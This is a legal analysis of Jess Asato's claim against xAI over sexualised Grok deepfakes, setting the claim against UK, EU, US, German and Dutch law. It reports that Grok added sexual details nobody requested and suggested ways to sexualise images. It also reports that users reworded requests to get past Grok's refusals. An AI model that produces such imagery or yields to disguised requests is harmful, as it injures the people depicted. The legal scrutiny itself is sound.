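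Stability pointed out that Getty's lawyers had earlier accepted that users who prompt a model to make child abuse images are the ones who commit the offence. The judge agreed, but said watermarks were different because, unlike pornography or violent images, they may appear without the user seeking them. She added that whether people feel responsible for an image may depend on whether they deliberately tried to produce it. xAI will certainly quote those passages, because people deliberately sought sexualised images of Asato.

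Even so, they do not establish that a developer is never liable for what its users request. The judge was discussing how ordinary consumers would perceive a trade mark, and was not asked to decide who misuses private information. She also made her finding on control in a case where liability is strict, so she did not have to consider what Stability knew.

Getty's separate copyright appeal, which the Court of Appeal heard in June 2026, is unlikely to help either side. It concerns whether the model is an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, and a ruling on that would not settle who is responsible for a picture that a user requested.

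### The architect analogy and the law of negligence

Asato's solicitor, Ravi Naik, has compared the developer of an AI system to an architect. He also argues, as The Next Web reported, that xAI's design decisions "should carry legal consequences". The comparison is appealing because when a balcony collapses under a normal number of guests, nobody blames the guests, and the architect may be liable even years after finishing the drawings.

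Architects are mostly liable for buildings that fail, and much less often for what people do inside them. If a tenant attacks a neighbour in a badly lit stairwell, the neighbour will find it difficult to sue the person who designed the stairs. The law is generally reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged nearby buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable. However, the owner had not known that anyone was starting fires there, whereas xAI had much clearer warning.

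The analogy also belongs most naturally to negligence, which Asato has not pleaded, probably because negligence does not normally compensate for distress alone. In her claim, the analogy fits the duty of data protection by design better than it fits the privacy tort.

Comparing xAI to an architect understates its role, because an architect hands over the building and leaves, while xAI kept running Grok after designing it and supplied each picture. A closer comparison would be an architect who also manages the building and has staff at the door.

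The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final statement on liability for AI harms on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce thinks existing English law can handle most such cases, mainly through contract and negligence. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* summarises the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does on its own. On that approach, xAI would be more exposed to liability for details Grok added to a picture than for those the user had specified.

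The statement *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only part of Asato's case. It deals with harm that is not deliberate, but whoever asked for the assault video presumably meant to hurt her. It also excludes data protection, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. The statement does not bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya, in *AI and liability* (2026), expects courts to consider it.

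Two of its conclusions are still useful. One is that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system the way an employer is for an employee, because the system is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. Asato therefore cannot argue that xAI is liable as Grok's employer, and has to show that what Grok did was xAI's own act.

The other conclusion concerns defamation, the subject closest to her privacy claim. In its draft, the Taskforce asked whether an AI developer was a "primary" or "secondary" publisher. In the final version, it asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Mishcon de Reya reports that a company is more likely to meet this test if it reviews the output manually, or if it deliberately deploys the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. No one at xAI seems to have reviewed the pictures of Asato, but an account that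 automatically answers strangers in public fits the second description well. A judge deciding the privacy claim could apply the same reasoning if Asato proves that xAI ran the account.

### Three requests for a picture

The wording of a request could change the result. For example, three users might each find a news photograph of Asato and ask Grok to edit it.

One user asks for a picture of Asato in a bikini, and the picture shows exactly that. The *Amstrad* argument is strongest here, because the user had the idea and got what he wanted. The *Getty* ruling on watermarks helps Asato less, since the picture contains nothing he didn't ask for. Joint liability would probably fail unless she could show that xAI encouraged such requests and knew enough about them. She could still argue that xAI is directly liable, because its system made the picture and Grok's account posted it. I think Grok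 is more like a studio than a photocopier, since a photocopier needs an original and this picture did not exist until Grok made it. But a judge who sees Grok as a photocopier will reject the argument for direct liability.

If another user asks for an image of Asato in a summer dress and Grok returns something sexual, the user may have done nothing wrong. In that case, xAI can't be liable for sharing in the user's wrong, and Asato would have to rely on direct liability. She would have a strong case because, like Getty's watermark, the sexual content came from the system and only the developer could have prevented it.

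On Asato's account, the assault video falls between those two examples, because a user requested a degrading scene and Grok added details to it. That user may have liked the added details, unlike someone who finds a watermark across his picture. But approving them afterwards does not make him their author, and xAI could be directly liable for them even if the court held the user responsible for the rest. The judge might then have to decide how much of Asato's distress the added details caused, which could be close to impossible for a single short video.

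xAI's position is strongest with the last user, who knows that Grok refuses to undress real people and disguises the request to get it through. xAI did not intend the result and had tried to prevent it, and the user's deception makes it hard to say that the company deliberately ignored the misuse. In the trade mark cases discussed in *Getty*, European judges likewise declined to hold an advertiser liable for what an independent business did against its express wishes. xAI takes a similar view of misuse in the United States, where, as Claims Journal reported, it has sued a man it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material.

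A user's deception would not fully excuse xAI, because its system would still have made and posted the picture. Much would depend on how good the safeguard was. A developer that has known for months that a slight change of wording defeats its filter can hardly call each failure a surprise. For the first pictures of Asato, though, xAI may not be able to argue deception at all, because there was not yet a rule against bikini edits on X and a paying user had nothing to disguise.

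## Why the claim targets the model maker and not the host

Asato has sued only xAI, although X displayed the pictures of her and at first refused to take them down. English law gives a company that stores other people's content a defence that it does not give to a company that makes content. Her solicitor, Naik, explained the choice to sue xAI by saying that "this content existed because of design choices made by engineers at xAI", according to Hello Rayo's *Lowestoft MP Jess Asato suing Elon Musk's xAI over Grok deepfakes*.

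### How regulation 19 protects a host

The hosting defence is in regulation 19 of *The Electronic Commerce (EC Directive) Regulations 2002*, which remained in force after Brexit. It covers a service that stores "information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning anyone who uses it. The provider is not liable for damages or criminal penalties for storing that information as long as it does not actually know that the material is unlawful. Against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that would have made the unlawfulness apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it keeps the defence only if it removes the material promptly. The defence also fails if the user was acting under the provider's authority or control.

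A complaint therefore matters because it can give the provider knowledge of the unlawful material. Under regulation 22, a court considers whether the complaint arrived through a contact channel the provider had published, and how fully it identified the sender, the location of the material and the reason it was unlawful. A vague complaint may not be enough. X rejected Asato's February complaint in March, but the press reports do not give the complaint's wording, so it is hard to say whether X would have lost the defence at that point.

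The protection in regulation 19 is narrower than the American immunity under section 230, and it does not prevent a court from ordering a host to stop an infringement. Even if regulation 19 covered xAI, it could bar Asato's claim for damages but not the declaration or the order she wants.

The High Court considered the defence in August in *Roadget v Whaleco* (2026), in which the fashion retailer Shein sued its rival Temu over photographs in product listings. Merchants had uploaded the photographs, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shein v Temu* (2026), and Temu removed thousands of listings after Shein notified it. Mrs Justice Bacon found that Temu had not infringed copyright. She added that regulation 19 would have protected Temu anyway. According to a case note by the barristers' chambers 11 South Square, this was because Temu was an intermediary, lacked the necessary knowledge and removed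 the photographs promptly. She described Temu's role as "mere technical, automatic and passive", as quoted by the law firm DWF.

No news report shows that xAI relies on regulation 19. The Claims Journal article quotes only parts of the company's defence, so the argument could appear in the rest of it. Asato complains that xAI calls itself a "neutral bystander". That phrase resembles the language of hosting cases, but it is her wording of the company's position.

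### Is a picture from Grok user content?

Suppose a man makes a fake picture of Asato with a program on his own computer and uploads it to X. He has provided the finished picture and X has stored it, so X can rely on regulation 19 as a defence to a privacy claim until it learns what the picture is. If he asks Grok for the same picture instead, he provides a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and xAI's system produces the picture. The user has then not provided the picture that harms Asato, even though the two posts could look identical.

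The defence also covers only liability that results from storage. Asato complains that xAI generated and published the pictures, and neither act is storage.

xAI's best reply is that the user supplied the idea and software carried it out automatically, so the result is still the user's information in another form. That is reasonable for an edit that crops or brightens a photograph, since nearly everything in the result came from the user. It is much less convincing for an invented body or an invented assault. If Grok also rewrote the request and added details to it, xAI would be claiming that a user provided things he had never mentioned.

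European rulings on the same defence mostly favour Asato. *The hosting defence* (Cowper-Coles and Mountain, 2026) discusses two Court of Justice decisions. In *Cyando* (2021), one relevant question was whether a platform had intervened in the "creation or selection of content". In the more recent *WebGroup Czech Republic*, the court held that automation does not make a provider passive. A provider loses the defence if it uses an algorithm to decide, in its own interests, how and in what order content appears, because it then has control over that content. Grok went well beyond ordering content, because it produced the content itself.

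Neither of these post-2020 rulings binds an English judge. Cowper-Coles and Mountain think such rulings can still be highly persuasive if they build on older European cases, although English judges now interpret the 2002 regulations by domestic methods.

X has a better chance of using the defence for Grok's posts than xAI does. It could argue that it stored material provided by xAI, a separate company with an account on X. X would then have to show that xAI was not acting under X's authority or control. The group's ownership helps X here, because xAI's parent had bought X, not the reverse. But X announced some of the limits on what the Grok account would do, which suggests that it had authority over the account. X had also embedded Grok in its own service, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* points out, so it was a deployer as well as a host. A judge might not accept that a company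 merely stores the output of a feature it offers to its own users.

### Data protection claims and the Russmedia ruling

Regulation 19 probably does not apply to the data protection half of the case, whoever the defendant is. The 2002 regulations exclude questions about online services that the UK GDPR covers. They also do not apply to Acts passed after they were made, and Asato seeks her compliance order under a 2018 Act.

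In *CG v Facebook*, however, the Northern Irish courts suggested that the hosting rules could apply to data protection claims (Woods, 2025, *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*). The case predates the GDPR and does not bind an English court, but a defendant could still cite it.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Russmedia*. On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advert on a Romanian website that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court then found for Russmedia, ruling that it was merely a host, and a further appeal brought the question to the Court of Justice.

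The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the main reason was that the user wrote the advert, but it reached the public only because of the marketplace. Woods explains that the court also considered whether Russmedia had its own purposes. The site's terms allowed it to copy, modify and distribute users' content and pass it to partners, so Russmedia was not publishing solely on behalf of the advertiser.

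A marketplace must therefore identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advert unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent other sites from copying such adverts. The European hosting exemption does not release it from these duties, although Woods notes that the exemption still applies to claims outside data protection law.

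Lawyers disagree about how many other services the ruling affects. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, struggled to think of a platform for user content that would not be a controller on the court's reasoning. Reed Smith, another firm, thinks it is unclear how much the ruling depended on Russmedia's unusually broad terms, and suggests that it might not cover platforms with narrower terms. *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* (Keller, 2026) sets out ways for other platforms to argue that the new duties do not apply to them. Woods thinks any one of the court's reasons might be enough on its own, which supports applying the ruling more broadly. She also thinks the ruling could matter for non-consensual intimate images.

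English judges need not follow the ruling, but it has a fair chance of persuading them because it builds on *Fashion ID*, which they generally still follow. A judge might hesitate to impose the duty to check content before publication, because it would be a heavy burden for a site with millions of posts a day.

*Russmedia* would help Asato more in a claim against X than it does against xAI. She does not need it to defeat a hosting defence, because the exclusion in the 2002 regulations already largely rules that defence out. She can still use it as a comparison. If a website was a controller of an advert a stranger wrote, it is hard to see why a company would not be a controller of a picture its own system composed.

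### What Asato gains and loses by suing only xAI

The main advantage of suing the maker is that Asato can claim for harm done before anyone complained, because the claim starts from when Grok generated the picture. Under regulation 19, a host that doesn't know about a picture and acts quickly once it does owes no damages in privacy, however many people have already seen it. Hello Rayo quotes Asato saying that it "doesn't matter how quickly things were then repaired", which she described as the centre of her case.

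Suing xAI also avoids a long argument about X's moderation. The Next Web observed that the claim depends less on moderation than on whether a firm is directly responsible for what its system was designed to do. Only the developer can change how the model behaves, and Grok can still make another picture after a post is deleted.

But suing xAI and not X has disadvantages. X's refusal in March is probably the clearest example of a company leaving the pictures online after a complaint from Asato, but it is evidence against X, which she has not sued. Stanciuc reported that users reshared and discussed the images on X, and used them to generate more material. Asato will find it hard to recover damages from xAI for all of her distress if other people's reposts caused much of it.

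Asato also risks losing the part of her claim about publication, because the court may decide that X controlled the Grok account. She could still win on the generation of the pictures, but a picture that Grok made and nobody published would have hurt her far less. She will also need X's records to prove who ran the account. The court can order X to disclose them even though it is outside the case, but the test is stricter than for a defendant.

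Asato may be able to sue X later, since the time limit for claims of this kind is generally six years. Adding X would bring in a second defendant with its own lawyers, and in England the losing side usually pays most of the winner's costs. Suing a platform can also leave the claimant owing compensation. Shein lost its case against Temu and must compensate it for listings taken down under temporary court orders, though the court has yet to set the amount.

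### What the Online Safety Act requires of X

Parliament has dealt with platforms mainly through regulation. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a service where users can encounter one another's content must assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate measures to keep people from seeing it. Intimate image abuse is a priority category. The provider must minimise the time such material stays up, remove it swiftly once it knows about it, and give users an easy way to report it. These duties took effect in March 2025, well before the images of Asato.

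Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it.

The Act gives Asato no right to sue for a breach, and any fine would go to the state. A complaint to Ofcom might improve X's systems, but it could not lead to damages for her or to a ruling on her pictures.

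Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) opened on 12 January and concerns the Dublin company that provides X. In February, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from accounts it managed itself, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation to concentrate on illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images. It had found that users could view some pornography on X without proving they were adults, and X corrected the problem. Ofcom then set aside the questions about protecting children from harmful content without making findings on them.

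Ofcom stated on its website in October that it was still gathering evidence in the X case. Before any fine, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond, and it had not issued one. It planned another update by the end of the year. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) made a decision sound closer than it was when it reported that the case had entered a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties.

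Ofcom is also pressing other platforms. In September, it warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act regulates certain kinds of service, and a chatbot may not be one of them. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot is outside the Act if it talks to one person at a time, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, pictures it makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or if people can share them with other users of the service.

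Grok's public replies on X are therefore within the Act, but a picture made privately in the separate Grok app may not be, which is why Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images made there. Digital Policy Alert reported that Ofcom had decided xAI was outside its jurisdiction. That overstates Ofcom's position, because Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks for pornography. Ofcom also said that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots, so the gap may not be permanent.

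xAI might try to take an argument from the Act. Section 55 treats content as user-generated if a user generates it by means of an automated tool, which could describe a picture that someone requested from Grok. But that definition decides which content a platform has to police. It doesn't decide who is liable to the person in the picture, and the words in regulation 19 are different.

### The criminal offences

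Several different laws apply to a picture like the ones of Asato, and each is aimed at a different person.

| Who | Main law | Who can enforce it | Position for the images of Asato |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Sexual Offences Act 2003: section 66E (creating an intimate image of an adult without consent) and related offences of requesting and sharing one | Police and prosecutors; the victim can also sue in privacy | Creating and requesting became offences on 6 February 2026, after the first images; sharing already was one |
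| The supplier of an image-generating tool | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Police and prosecutors | In force from 29 June 2026; nobody has tested whether it covers a general-purpose model |
| The host | Online Safety Act 2023; ordinary civil law, subject to regulation 19 | Ofcom under the Act; the victim under civil law | Ofcom's investigation of X was open in October; Asato has not sued X |
| The developer | UK GDPR, if it is a controller; misuse of private information | The ICO; the victim in court | Asato's claim against xAI; no ruling yet |

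Prosecutors have already used the law against users. Computer Weekly reported the first conviction for creating such images in June. The man had uploaded pictures of women and a child to an AI platform to place them in sexual scenes. Monitoring software installed on his phone because of an earlier conviction led to his discovery. Most people who make these images have no such software, which is one reason victims look for a company to hold responsible.

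The tool offence covers Grok only if Grok counts as a thing "for use as" a generator of purported intimate images. Computer Weekly describes the offence as targeting tools "specifically designed" to create fake sexual pictures. On that reading, it would cover an app sold for undressing women in photos but not a general image model, even if many people misuse the model. Courts also tend to resolve real doubt about what a criminal offence covers in the defendant's favour.

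However, the phrase Slaughter and May quote from the Act does not include the word "specifically", and it covers adapting a thing as well as making or supplying one. A prosecutor might accept that Grok began as a general model but argue that xAI adapted it by adding a sexual setting and loosening its filters. xAI would answer that the setting was for fictional adult content, and that running a model on its own computers does not supply anyone with a "thing". The prosecutor could make this argument but would find it hard to win without evidence that xAI meant people to use Grok this way.

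Being American would not protect xAI, because the offence extends to conduct outside the UK, but the January pictures came too early for it.

### What section 66E can do for a claim about January

Asato's lawyers cite section 66E, according to JURIST, but it took effect on 6 February, so it cannot make the January pictures criminal. The offence also requires someone to create the image intentionally, and no evidence has emerged that anyone at xAI intended to create a picture of Asato. A criminal offence also does not normally give the victim a right to sue for damages unless Parliament intended it to.

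If Grok made any of the images on or after 6 February, the users who asked for them may have committed a crime under section 66E. That would strengthen Asato's argument that xAI did not process her data lawfully. The press reports do not date every image, so it is unclear whether the claim includes any from that period.

For the earlier pictures, the offence can serve only as evidence of what Parliament thought. Parliament created it in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, more than six months before users targeted Asato. A developer that kept track of British law could therefore have known that creating these images would soon be a crime. That supports her argument that xAI should have designed Grok with this risk in mind. It may also help show that a woman can reasonably expect people not to make such pictures of her. xAI can reply that the government chose when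 to bring the offence into force, and that a company need only comply with the law in force at the time.

Section 66E is more useful for the order Asato wants, which would restrain Grok in future. The judge would be considering pictures that users could no longer lawfully request, so xAI could not easily argue that the order would interfere with its customers' legitimate use.

The offence does not cover every picture in the case. The statutory definition of an intimate image includes sexual acts and exposed breasts, buttocks or genitals, and it treats parts covered only by underwear as exposed. The assault video has a good chance of meeting that definition because its content is sexual, even though it shows no nudity. A plain bikini edit may not meet it, and for such pictures Asato will have to rely mainly on privacy and data protection law.

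## How courts abroad have treated the argument that users are responsible

xAI's fullest statement of the case against users is a lawsuit it brought itself. In July 2026, it sued Terry Harwood, a man from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas, accusing him of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. According to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, no AI company is thought to have sued one of its users over a model's output before.

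xAI alleges that Harwood broke its terms of service. By its account, he opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to turn ordinary photographs into explicit images without the subjects' knowledge. Grok refused, xAI says, and Harwood kept altering his requests to get past the refusals. The company wants unspecified damages and an order permanently barring him from the service. Harwood faces separate criminal charges and had not publicly responded to the suit when The Next Web reported it. That report mentions no ruling.

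Even a complete win for xAI would not show that users alone are responsible, because the court has to decide what Harwood owed xAI under the terms, not what either of them owed the people in the photographs. Similarly, a car hire firm can sue a customer for drunk driving and still be liable to the pedestrian he hit, if the firm knew the brakes were faulty.

xAI also chose favourable facts. Its argument is that Grok tried to refuse and a determined man defeated it, whereas the users who targeted Asato around 11 January seem to have had only a subscription fee in their way.

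To show that it enforces its rules, xAI told the Texas court that it had suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent over 73,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes such reports to the police. It said the reports had led to nearly 250 arrests in 2026. The Next Web pointed out that the reports are evidence both that the filter works and that there is a lot of material to catch. The reports also suggest that xAI can often help trace a user, which the person in a picture can rarely do alone.

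### American claims about design and privacy

Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images of her. Her lawyers argue that Grok is an unreasonably dangerous product, so the claim depends more on how xAI designed it than on who requested the images.

xAI responded with a suit against her in Texas, arguing that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. According to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026), she called this "jurisdictional bullying". The company could try this only because the woman in the pictures had, on its account, also agreed to its terms.

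Those terms may help xAI less than it hopes. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that, in a separate privacy case brought by a Grok user, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms. That ruling was about where the user could sue, but a company that relies on its terms to make users responsible has the same problem if those users never properly agreed to them.

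A class action in California makes the design argument in more detail. A woman from South Carolina, suing as Jane Doe, filed Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 23 January on behalf of women in her position. She lists several points at which she says other developers prevent sexual deepfakes:

- They filter sexual images out of the training data.
- They hire outside testers to try to defeat the safeguards before release.
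- They block prompts that are likely to produce such a picture.
- They instruct the model not to make one.
- They run a separate check on the finished image before the user sees it.

Doe alleges that xAI left out these protections or applied them badly. She says of several that, if xAI had used them properly, the deepfakes "would never have been created". This argument about causation answers xAI's point about users fairly directly. Each picture required a request, but the request was not enough, because the same request to a competitor would have failed. "Never" is too strong, though, because if xAI is right about Harwood, a persistent user can sometimes get past a filter that stops most people.

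She also alleges that xAI profited from the requests. She compares the period before the January paywall to a free trial, after which Grok replied to non-subscribers with a link to a payment page. A judge might see this as ordinary pricing, but it makes xAI look more involved in what its customers were doing.

The reported rulings in the class action are procedural, and the women's allegations about design remain unproven. One judge let the women suing remain anonymous because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In late September, the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

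In March, teenagers filed another California class action with a more radical argument. According to Mother Jones' *Tennessee Teens Sue Elon Musk's xAI Over Child Sexual Abuse Images* (2026), they argue that nobody can stop a model that makes sexualised images of adults from making them of children. On that theory, xAI's mistake was offering sexual images at all, and better filters would not have fixed it. The theory may be hard to prove, because xAI can point to requests that Grok refused.

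### State claims about what xAI told the public

American states and cities have mostly avoided the question of who made a picture. Baltimore sued under consumer protection law, which concerns how a business treats and informs the public. Oregon and Virginia filed coordinated suits against SpaceX, X and xAI on 23 November. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states' main accusations are that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and falsely assured the public that strong protections were in place.

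Users cannot be blamed for the second accusation, because they did not write the company's assurances. The states need to prove what xAI promised and what it knew, but not whether Grok or the user was the author of an image. Virginia's lawyers argue that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The states want court orders against the practices, civil penalties and the return of illegal profits.

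New Mexico's suit of 1 December goes further by naming Musk himself. None of these state cases has produced a reported ruling on liability. The suits from Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico are so recent that the companies have had little time to answer.

### Section 230 and content that a model generates

The most important American defence for internet companies is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A platform can therefore be immune from liability for a post a user wrote, even after someone complains about it, but not for content the platform helped to create.

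The leading case on that line is *Fair Housing Council v Roommates.com* (2008), about a flatmate-finding website that required users to state their sex and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped to develop that content and could be liable if the content was discriminatory. But the site was immune for what users wrote in an open comments box, because it had given them a neutral tool and had not encouraged anything unlawful.

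xAI would say that a prompt box is like the comments box. The comparison works for the user's words, which Grok's operator did not write. It works much less well for the picture, since Roommates.com published what people typed and Grok turned a sentence into something new. If Grok also added sexual details to the request, the company helped to create exactly the part that caused the harm.

During argument in a 2023 Supreme Court case about Google, Justice Gorsuch suggested that section 230 would not protect content that AI generates, but his remark was not a ruling. The early chatbot cases did not test the point either, because the defendants made other arguments. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), for example, a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and the company relied on free speech. The Florida judge let her continue with claims that treated the chatbot app as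 a product. None of the reported rulings in the Grok cases decides whether section 230 covers a picture that Grok made.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A Minnesota law prohibits website operators and software developers from letting people create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not shown in the original photograph. The penalty can reach $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue. The governor signed the law on 7 May 2026 after lawmakers passed it with one vote against.

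Minnesota's law exempts services that require technical skill from the user, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), the state's brief against an emergency order. The exemption separates Grok from Photoshop, much as the expert witness in *Getty* did, and places more responsibility on a developer when its system does more of the work.

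Minnesota's test of realism is also relevant to xAI's defence in London. The test is whether a reasonable person would believe that the body part belongs to the person shown, however absurd the scene. Under that test, it would not help xAI to show that nobody could believe an MP had been in such a situation.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, claiming that it violated the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The case produced an odd reversal of roles. xAI described Grok Imagine, its image generator, as a tool for making "images and videos that users create". In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the state agreed, and used the point against the company. If users are the speakers, it argued, xAI has no speech of its own to protect, and the law regulates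 a product feature.

The state also argued that xAI could not claim to represent its users, because xAI forbids them to undress real people in pictures and has sued some who did. The state thus used xAI's suit against Harwood, which supports the company's argument that users are responsible, as evidence that xAI and those users are opponents.

Minnesota's argument shows that calling Grok a tool does not settle who is liable. A government can accept that users create the images and still hold the toolmaker liable for supplying the tool. The label also has a disadvantage for xAI in American law. If Grok's images are the users' speech, xAI can more easily invoke section 230 but has a weaker free speech claim of its own, and the reverse is true if they are xAI's speech.

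Critics of xAI have also found fault with the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) objected that the law is not limited to images made without consent, so it could penalise xAI when someone edits a photograph of themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version but opposed the final one. The US Justice Department largely backed xAI's free speech arguments, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

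Judge Donovan Frank refused an emergency order on 31 July, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. On 4 September, he also refused to suspend the law during the case. He found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But he did not decide whether the law was constitutional, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted.

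xAI then won on appeal, at least for now. On 2 October, the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while the case continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports. Nobody can tell from it whether the judges accepted any argument about users.

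Asato's lawyers could use one of xAI's statements in Minnesota to support the argument that the company has some control over the images its users can get. xAI told the court that, if the law took effect, it would have "no practical choice but to restrict" Grok's image editing. The company was explaining how the law would harm its business, but it could only restrict editing if it had some of that control.

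### German rulings on AI output

German courts have dealt with the question more directly. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court granted Campact, a campaign organisation, an interim injunction against xAI. Grok had falsely told X users that Campact received taxpayers' money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because it appeared under Grok's account, and it was no defence that software had written it.

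This is probably the foreign ruling closest to Asato's argument about publication, because it involves the same developer and chatbot, and public replies on the same platform. But the injunction is provisional. The user in that case had also asked a question and received a falsehood he had not requested, while the users in Asato's case asked for sexualised pictures. The reasoning therefore applies better to any details Grok added than to a bikini edit a user requested.

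In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), the Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for ChatGPT's output because they had written the prompts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs when users asked for them. The court held OpenAI responsible for reproducing the lyrics because OpenAI had chosen the training data and ran the models, and simple requests had been enough to produce the lyrics.

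The Munich court held the developer responsible even though users had asked for the lyrics they received. In *Getty*, nobody wanted the watermarks, so the German judgment is more useful to Asato for the pictures that users requested in plain terms.

xAI has two decent answers. The song lyrics came from OpenAI's training, whereas a user may have supplied the photograph of Asato, and even the idea for the scene. The Munich judges also relied on how simple the prompts were, so a longer and more specific request might shift some responsibility to the user. A short request to put a woman in a bikini is about as simple as a request for lyrics. A request for an assault scene may not be, and the wording will matter if Asato can obtain it. The judgment was open to appeal, and it concerned copyright, which protects a work whether or not the person who copies it meant any harm.

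### The Amsterdam case against xAI and X

Offlimits, the Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, sued the developer and the platform together. It kept the claim narrow so that a judge could decide it quickly. It sought only an order to stop Grok from undressing people living in the Netherlands without their consent and from making child abuse material, and did not ask for damages. It had written to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop and agree to pay €100,000 for each day they did not. Offlimits says they neither complied nor gave a substantive answer before the case began. The court set a hearing for 12 March.

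Much of the summons concerns the EU's GDPR. Offlimits argued that xAI was a controller because it had designed the model, decided which requests and results to allow, and built in a sexual setting. It also quoted the passage of *Russmedia* in which the Court of Justice held that a marketplace could not escape responsibility as a controller "on the ground that it did not itself determine the content" of the advert. xAI has made nearly the same argument to the High Court in London, saying that it did not determine the content of users' prompts.

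Offlimits found further support in xAI's own documents. The company's privacy notice for Europe, which also applies to people in the UK, names X.AI LLC as the controller of personal information. The notice is addressed to people who use the service, so it does not settle who is the controller of a picture of somebody else. xAI's terms also let it copy, modify, publish and publicly display users' content for any purpose, which makes them about as broad as Russmedia's were.

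Offlimits' researchers, who tested Grok with photographs of people who had agreed to take part, also reported that Grok itself suggested ways to make images sexual. This allegation could matter under English rules on joint liability, because a developer whose system makes such suggestions comes closer to inducing a wrong than Amstrad did by selling tape recorders. But there is no evidence that Grok made such suggestions to anyone who targeted Asato.

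Offlimits only partly distinguished the developer from the platform. It accused X alone of breaching the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and said that X could have prevented the harm by not integrating Grok. Elsewhere, it treated the two companies as one, such as when it said that "Grok and X" had designed the model together. That approach made sense when all the defendants were before the court, but it would help Asato much less, because she has sued only the developer and must prove what xAI itself did.

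In March 2026, the Amsterdam court made an order backed by a financial penalty. The order is provisional because it was made in summary proceedings, and the court could not award compensation to anyone in the pictures because Offlimits had not asked for any. An English judge would give weight only to the court's reasons, not to Offlimits' allegations.

### What an English court could use

English judges may consider these foreign rulings but do not have to follow them. A ruling is more useful to them mainly if its reasoning does not rely on a statute that England lacks.

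| Foreign reasoning | Legal basis | Likely use in Asato's case |
|---|---|---|
| A company is responsible for what its chatbot's account posts | German civil law (Hamburg) | Good on publication, if she proves that xAI ran the account |
| A simple request leaves responsibility with the developer | German copyright law (Munich) | Fairly good on control; weaker if the user supplied the photograph |
| A controller need not have written the content | EU data protection law (*Russmedia*, cited by Offlimits) | Strong on her data protection claim |
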